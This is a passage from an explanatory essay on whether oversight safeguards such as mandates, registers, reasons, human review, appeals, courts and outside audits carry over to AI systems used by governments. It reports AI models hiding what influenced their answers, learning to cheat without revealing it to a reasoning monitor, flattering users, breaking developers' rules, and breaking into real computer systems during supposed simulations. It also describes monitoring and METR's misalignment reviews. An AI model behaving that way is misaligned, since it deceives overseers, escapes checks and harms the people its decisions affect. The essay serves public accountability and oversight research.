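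The more worrying precedent also involves a contractor. Fujitsu supplied the British Post Office with Horizon, an accounting system that showed shortfalls at branches where no money was missing. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post offices, largely on its evidence. The Post Office insisted that the system was reliable, and the defendants could not inspect it to prove otherwise. Many judges and juries accepted what Horizon reported, even though nobody had formally delegated to it the power to decide who was a thief.

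Rost writes that replacing personnel "has no analogue" when the delegate isn't a person, but a government can replace a supplier. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using the company's software. The order gave the executive strong control over a supplier, but the dispute was about how the AI could be used, not how well it worked. An agency can lose a useful system this way, much as a trade commission can lose a capable commissioner.

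The claim that independent bodies are the closest precedent is therefore too broad. It fits best where a legislature gives an AI system a general goal, lets it choose the means and shields it from ministers, which neither the US nor the Albanian government has done. The law on contractors and appeals is a closer precedent for the AI that governments already use. Independent bodies are still a useful guide to overseeing experts, and Caputo's argument depends only on that. In the US, the overseers may be getting weaker. Caputo notes that the federal government is cutting its expert staff as it adopts AI, and an agency that loses the people who could do the work themselves will find it harder to tell when a system has done it badly.

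## Which safeguards have carried over to AI systems

Because an AI system has no job or reputation to lose, safeguards have to apply to the people who choose, supply and use it. As of late 2026, the main rules meant to do this are the European Union's AI Act, a White House memorandum, a Canadian directive and Britain's data protection law.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide benefit claims or weigh evidence in criminal cases. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them that July. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for checking compliance. Under the amended *Article 113*, the duties will apply to most public-sector uses from December 2, 2027.

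Public authorities have even longer, until August 2, 2030, for high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin. This date was in the original Act, as part of the transitional rules reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The law firm Cooley instead lists it as a new deadline for every high-risk system intended for public authorities. Under the transitional rules, an authority that buys a newly released system in 2028 must comply at once, while one that has used a system since 2026 can wait until 2030.

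In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave American federal agencies a year to start testing high-impact AI before use, assessing its effects, monitoring it and offering people human review. An agency must stop using a system that does not meet these requirements, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum replaced one from 2024 that also required agencies to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them. OMB dropped that requirement without a vote in Congress, and could drop the others the same way.

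### Who writes the mandate

A statute sets the mandate of an officer who decides benefits claims. An AI system that decides those claims is subject to the same statute, but it also comes with rules written by its developer. OpenAI publishes a "Model Spec" and Anthropic a "constitution", which describe how their models should behave and which instructions take priority. For OpenAI's models, the company's own rules rank above the instructions of an organization that deploys the model, such as a ministry, and those instructions rank above the requests of the person using the model.

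These documents have strengths by Tucker's standards, since they are public and rank their objectives. But no legislature approved them, and the companies can rewrite them at any time. The same is true of the companies' safety policies. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop, whatever its competitors did, if it could not show that risks were low. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needed the flexibility. Walsh's warning about central banks that write their own mandates applies more strongly to these companies, because a central bank needs a legislature to change its statute.

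Publishing a rule also does not ensure that a model follows it. In 2025, Jifan Zhang and colleagues tested twelve models with more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, such as fairness and business success. OpenAI's models were much more likely to break the company's published rules on requests where they disagreed sharply with one another. The models that graded the answers often disagreed about whether an answer had broken the rules, much as lawyers disagree about a vague statute.

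The mandate has carried over only partly to AI systems. Governments can set terms when they buy a system. In December 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told agencies to require that language models be truthful and ideologically neutral. This gives the executive some control over the mandate, though "neutral" is no easier to measure than "just and reasonable". European law gives some of that control to the supplier. The EU AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires an authority to use a high-risk system according to the supplier's instructions. This is sensible for safety, as it is with a medicine, but it lets a company decide part of what the authority may do.

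### Registers and notices

Outsiders can question a system only if they know it exists. The American inventory of AI uses is the most complete attempt so far to inform them, despite its gaps. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires departments to score a system's likely impact from one to four and publish the assessment before using the system. They must also tell people that a decision will be automated and explain the result. In 2024 a team led by Joanna Redden listed 303 automated tools in Canadian government, while departments had published fewer than 30 assessments. Some of those tools fall outside the directive, so the difference does not prove that departments broke the rules, but it shows how much a register can leave out.

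Since 2024, British government policy, though not law, has required central departments to publish records of their algorithms. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025. The EU's rule will be stricter. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, public authorities may not use a high-risk system if they find it is missing from the EU's database. This gives suppliers a commercial reason to register, which the British and Canadian rules lack, but the rule is in the part of the Act that has been postponed. Publication has therefore carried over only partly, and best where somebody outside the department compiles the list.

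### Whether a model's reasons are its real ones

The duty to give reasons protects people only if the reasons are true. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that appeared to reveal the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 model 39 percent. The rest of the time, the models gave other justifications. A benefits system that did the same could refuse a claim because of the applicant's surname but give missing payslips as the reason.

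Those models are now old, and the hints were artificial. Later evidence is more encouraging about a different use of written reasoning, detecting misbehavior. In December 2025 Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught much more misbehavior than one that saw only its actions and answers, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor. This may not last, because other OpenAI researchers had found earlier that year that a model penalized in training for writing down a plan to cheat can learn to cheat without writing it down. Developers therefore try not to grade the reasoning itself, but Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists exposing reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot" among the practices discussed in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

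In 2025, Caputo hoped that AI might give truer reasons than officials do, but that has become a long-term hope. The 2026 paper advises courts not to rely on explanations for now, because an agency could explain a system's output plausibly without showing that the system works. Caputo suggests testing a stated reason against the system's behavior in similar cases. An auditor could resubmit the refused claim with a different surname, or with the payslips included, and see whether the answer changes. An auditor can't test an official this way, because the official will remember the first decision.

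Governments have extended the duty to give reasons to AI systems, but the reasons aren't yet as useful for checking decisions. The judges in the airbag case could find a gap in the agency's reasoning because the agency had to defend the reasons it had actually acted on. A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its decision, so a gap may show only that the explanation is bad.

### Choosing, updating and withdrawing a model

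A government appoints an AI system by buying it and removes it by ending the contract. In some ways this gives the government more control than it has over a central bank governor. It can test several systems on past cases before choosing one, and no law protects the one it chooses from removal. The harder problem is that the supplier can change the system after the government buys it.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. Business customers can usually choose a fixed version, which avoids such surprises. But suppliers retire old versions, often within a year or two, so the supplier effectively sets the model's term of office and chooses its successor.

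During a dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Part of its case was that a supplier able to influence its models after delivery could interfere with military operations. Anthropic denied in court filings that it could alter or switch off a model running on the military's own systems.

On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation, two to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A month earlier, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The September ruling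 still stood in mid-November.

The majority's concern is legitimate and applies to any company that maintains the models it sells, whatever its views on weapons. A ministry that processes benefit claims on a supplier's computers is more exposed than the military was when using its own. Punishing one supplier that had objected to the government's plans left the others with the same power to change their models. A general response would be to require every supplier to announce changes, let the customer test them first and keep the old version available during testing.

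Ministers need no special power to override an AI system, because no law makes it independent of them. Australian and Canadian ministers must act openly when they override their central banks, but ministers have no such duty when they override an AI system. A minister could have a system's instructions changed so that it refused more claims, and parliament and the claimants might not find out. Governments can therefore remove a system, but they don't fully control changes to it and don't have to disclose the changes they make themselves.

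### Do human reviewers correct errors?

Almost every set of rules relies on human review. The European Commission's *Article 14* explains that high-risk systems must allow people to oversee them, with measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. An authority must assign this oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. In Canada, a person must make the final decision at the two highest impact levels. In early 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it easier under British law to automate significant decisions, provided that people can contest them and ask for a human to intervene.

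The British protection applies only to decisions without "meaningful human involvement". An authority can therefore avoid it by having an official approve each decision, unless a regulator or court finds that the official's involvement was not meaningful in practice.

Poland's job centers are a discouraging example of human override. From 2014 a computer sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get, and officials could change the result. The Panoptykon Foundation found that they changed it in 0.58 percent of cases. Officials lacked time and worried about justifying a change to their supervisors. The computer had only the answers to a short questionnaire, so it seems unlikely that the rate was low because the computer was nearly always right.

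Reviewers did better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-protection hotline use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that a technical fault had given some families the wrong score for a time. The staff did not know about the fault, yet they were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. They had a basis for disagreeing because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records.

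In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Adding AI helped when people were better at the task, but adding people usually made the results worse when the AI was better. So human review may add least when AI outperforms people, which is when an agency has the best reason to use it.

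Human review can leave the number of errors almost unchanged if reviewers also overturn correct decisions. Suppose a system decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer corrects 20 of these errors but also overturns 2 percent of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 19 new ones. The total falls only from 50 to 49, although the agency has paid someone to read all 1,000 files and can truthfully report that a human checked every decision.

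Caputo proposes auditing reviewers at random, tracking how often they disagree with the system, and requiring written reasons in the most important cases. Agencies could also insert cases with known errors to see whether reviewers notice, as airports do when they show X-ray screeners fake images of weapons. None of the four sets of rules clearly requires this. Human review has carried over in law, but governments have little evidence that their reviews work.

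Appeals have carried over better, because people can usually appeal a decision whether a person or a program made it. In Britain, claimants win roughly two-thirds of the disability benefit cases that reach a tribunal hearing. The tribunal hears the claimant in person and decides the case afresh, which matters more than who or what made the first decision. But most people who are refused never appeal, so a system can make many wrong decisions before a tribunal notices the pattern.

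### From Loomis to Luxembourg

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in 2013 to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after prosecutors had linked him to a shooting. A Wisconsin judge sentenced him to six years in prison, referring to a high risk score from a program called COMPAS. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret. The state's Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2016 because he could check the answers and criminal record that went into the program, and because the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But Loomis could not find out how much each answer counted, or whether the weights made sense. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

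European courts have since been stricter. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, a Dutch system that combined data from several agencies to flag possible benefit fraud, because neither citizens nor judges could verify how it worked. That August the English Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police, which had scanned crowds with facial recognition without checking whether the software was less accurate for women or ethnic minorities. The supplier would not disclose its training data. The judges found the refusal understandable but held that the police could not pass their legal duty on to a company.

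Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice go further. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the court held that a credit score can count as an automated decision in itself if a bank "draws strongly" on it, so an organization can't escape the rules just by having an employee act on the score. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of how the company that ran the check had used her data to reach the result. This was more than Loomis received, although he faced six years in prison. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to give the information to a court or regulator, which would decide what she could see.

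Both cases involved private companies, but the same data protection law covers most public authorities, so Europeans already have some of the rights that the AI Act has postponed. Court review has carried over in Europe but only partly in the United States, where *Loomis* is still the leading case on risk scores in sentencing. In the European cases, judges mostly asked whether the authority had checked what it should have, as they do with human agencies. They could answer that without understanding the software, but they needed a claimant who knew it existed and could keep a lawsuit going for years.

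### METR and the evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluation of AI is best developed for the risks of the models themselves, and Anthropic's case is the most detailed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviews the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) agreed that the risk had been low as of July. Their best guess was that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on unpublished examples, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

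The reviewers had only Anthropic's own internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions. A second METR team then received much more access. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the team again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. Without internal access, outsiders could hardly have raised this disagreement about whether Anthropic had applied its own rules correctly.

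Readers cannot check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR did secure the right to reveal the redactions. The Treasury's secret contract with the Bank of England creates a similar problem, but members of Parliament can at least demand to see that contract and embarrass a minister who refuses.

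Preparing material for outside reviewers can uncover mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. It found them by searching about 141,000 records of past tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of records, which staff noticed only while gathering material for METR. Those records contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious. METR's reviews have also led to corrections. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version.

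Amodei has compared evaluators who work inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, too few staff, and close social ties to people at AI companies, which METR itself discloses. The first objection is the most serious, because a bank can't remove a supervisor it dislikes. The findings so far suggest that METR is willing to criticize its host, but its access depends on the host tolerating the criticism.

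A public authority also learns little from these reviews about its own use of AI, because a model that is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe may still misread the rules on housing benefit. Public auditors are better placed to check for such errors. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies and found that only three met its basic requirements. Few countries have done anything as systematic, so outside evaluation has only partly carried over.

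The table sets out how far each safeguard has come.

| Safeguard | Counterpart for AI | Required in late 2026 | Evidence | Carried over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Developer's rules and contract terms | Contract terms in the US | Models sometimes break developers' rules | Partly |
| Publication | Registers, notices, impact assessments | US, Canada and Britain; EU from December 2027 | Registers are incomplete | Partly |
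| True reasons | The model's explanation | Explanations under Canadian rules and EU data law | Models often omit what influenced them | Not yet |
| Appointment and removal | Buying, updating and withdrawing a model | US agencies must drop systems that fail the rules | Suppliers can still change or retire models | Partly |
| Public override | Changing or stopping the system | No general duty to do so openly | None | No |
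| Human review | An official who checks the output | US, Canada and Britain; EU from December 2027 | Works if reviewers have their own information | Partly |
| Appeal | The same appeal as for a human decision | Existing benefit and administrative law | Corrects errors for those who appeal | Yes |
| Court review | Lawsuits over the system or its results | Existing law, strongest in Europe | Several systems struck down or restricted | Yes in Europe, partly in the US |
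| Outside evaluation | Audits and reviews such as METR's | Mostly voluntary | Has found missed incidents and weak evidence | Partly |

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Two governments have shown what happens when these safeguards are missing or fail, though neither used advanced AI. From 2015 Australia used an automated scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to find people who had been overpaid benefits. Claimants reported their income every two weeks, but the software divided their annual income, taken from tax office records, by 26 and treated the result as what they had earned in each fortnight.

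Averaging annual income across fortnights works only for people with steady earnings. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and honestly reported no income while claiming benefits. The software spread the annual total of A$26,000 evenly, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and flagged the person as having hidden income for six months. The government then demanded repayment unless the person could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before.

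Officials had previously checked about 20,000 such mismatches a year themselves. Once the scheme removed most of that work, the government was soon sending up to 20,000 notices a week. It claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people who did not owe it, and collected around A$750 million. It later refunded the money and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, and a settlement announced in 2025 added another A$475 million. In 2023, a royal commission that had heard from the families of people who had killed themselves called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

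Some safeguards operated, but the government ignored them. Its lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled that the debts had no legal basis. The department did not appeal, so the rulings remained unpublished and bound nobody else. Each ruling could correct one person's debt, but the department continued to send notices to others. The government did not concede that a debt was unlawful until November 2019, when Deanna Amato took hers to the Federal Court.

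The Dutch scandal resulted from a harsh rule as well as software. Parents who received childcare benefit had to pay part of the cost. If they could not prove they had paid their full share, the tax authority demanded the whole benefit back, so a family that could not account for €300 might have to repay €10,000. The authority also treated thousands of parents as fraudsters on little evidence and refused to let them pay in installments.

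From 2013 a risk-scoring model helped select applications for officials to check, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials then reviewed the applications by hand, but Amnesty International found that the system gave them no information about why it had flagged a family. They therefore began each review with a suspicion they could not test. The highest Dutch administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

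The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its discriminatory use of nationality data. The state pays at least €30,000 to each parent it recognizes as a victim. There are around 40,000 of them, so the total is at least €1.2 billion before any payments for larger losses.

A more capable AI system would probably have detected the problem with Robodebt's method of averaging a year's income across 26 fortnights. But once people knew the method, they could easily demonstrate the mistake with a calculator. If a language model misjudged claims in a subtler way, a claimant would have nothing as simple to show a tribunal.

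### Caputo's dossier, trigger and audit

Caputo offers the most detailed plan for closing these gaps. Whenever an agency relies on a new AI system to make rules or decide cases, the record that courts review would include a "Model and System Dossier". The dossier would describe what the system decides and whether officials use their power to disagree with it. It would also cover training data, error rates for different groups, attempts to make the system fail, plans for monitoring it and a log of every change. It would name the official responsible, so that legislators know whom to question, and list anything the supplier insisted on keeping secret. A tool that sorts the mail would need much less documentation than one that recommends refusing disability benefits.

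The second proposal is that when a new version of a model changes results enough, the agency should be treated as having in effect changed the rule that the model applies. Caputo would then require the agency to update the dossier, give public notice and explain the expected effects. Courts would consider whether the update had changed approval rates, the factors behind decisions, the treatment of particular groups or the basic design of the system. Similarly, EU law applies its full rules to an older high-risk system if its design changes significantly.

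Approval rates alone would make a poor trigger. If the old and new versions each approve 60 percent of a million claims but disagree about 5 percent of them, 50,000 claims get a different decision even though the overall rate is unchanged. An agency could find such disagreements by running both versions on the same past cases before it switched.

Under Caputo's third proposal, courts would presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had completed the dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent verification. This presumption would replace deference based on the agency's expertise. Someone refused a benefit could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests had missed, with evidence from the dossier. If a flawed system had handled millions of claims, Caputo would often have courts order the agency to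 fix the problem without canceling every decision.

Caputo acknowledges several weaknesses. Models may invent reasons, reviewers may approve whatever they see, and suppliers may resist audits or make themselves hard to replace. Officials may also hide a political choice inside a technical setting. The largest uncertainty is cost. The plan improves on existing procedure only if auditing becomes cheaper relative to the complexity of the systems, for instance because one audit can support many decisions. Caputo concedes that if costs rise as fast as complexity, the dossier will only add paperwork. This could easily happen because suppliers replace their models so often.

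Robodebt had a problem that more documentation would not solve. An auditor who tested whether the software divided annual income by 26 correctly would have passed it. The fault was in the instruction, and the government's lawyers had already identified it. If a court had deferred to such an audit, Amato's case might have been harder to win, unless the standards also required the auditor to compare the results with people's actual earnings.

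The plan also needs auditors who can report unwelcome findings without losing their jobs. Caputo would combine units inside each agency with inspectors general, the government's AI standards center, the Government Accountability Office and perhaps, for the most important systems, a reviewer in the White House budget office. Most of these work for the president. Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general in January 2025, and since *Slaughter* Congress has been much less able to protect such officials. The president has less control over the Government Accountability Office because it works for Congress. But it can only recommend changes, and Caputo acknowledges that it would need more technical staff to do these audits.
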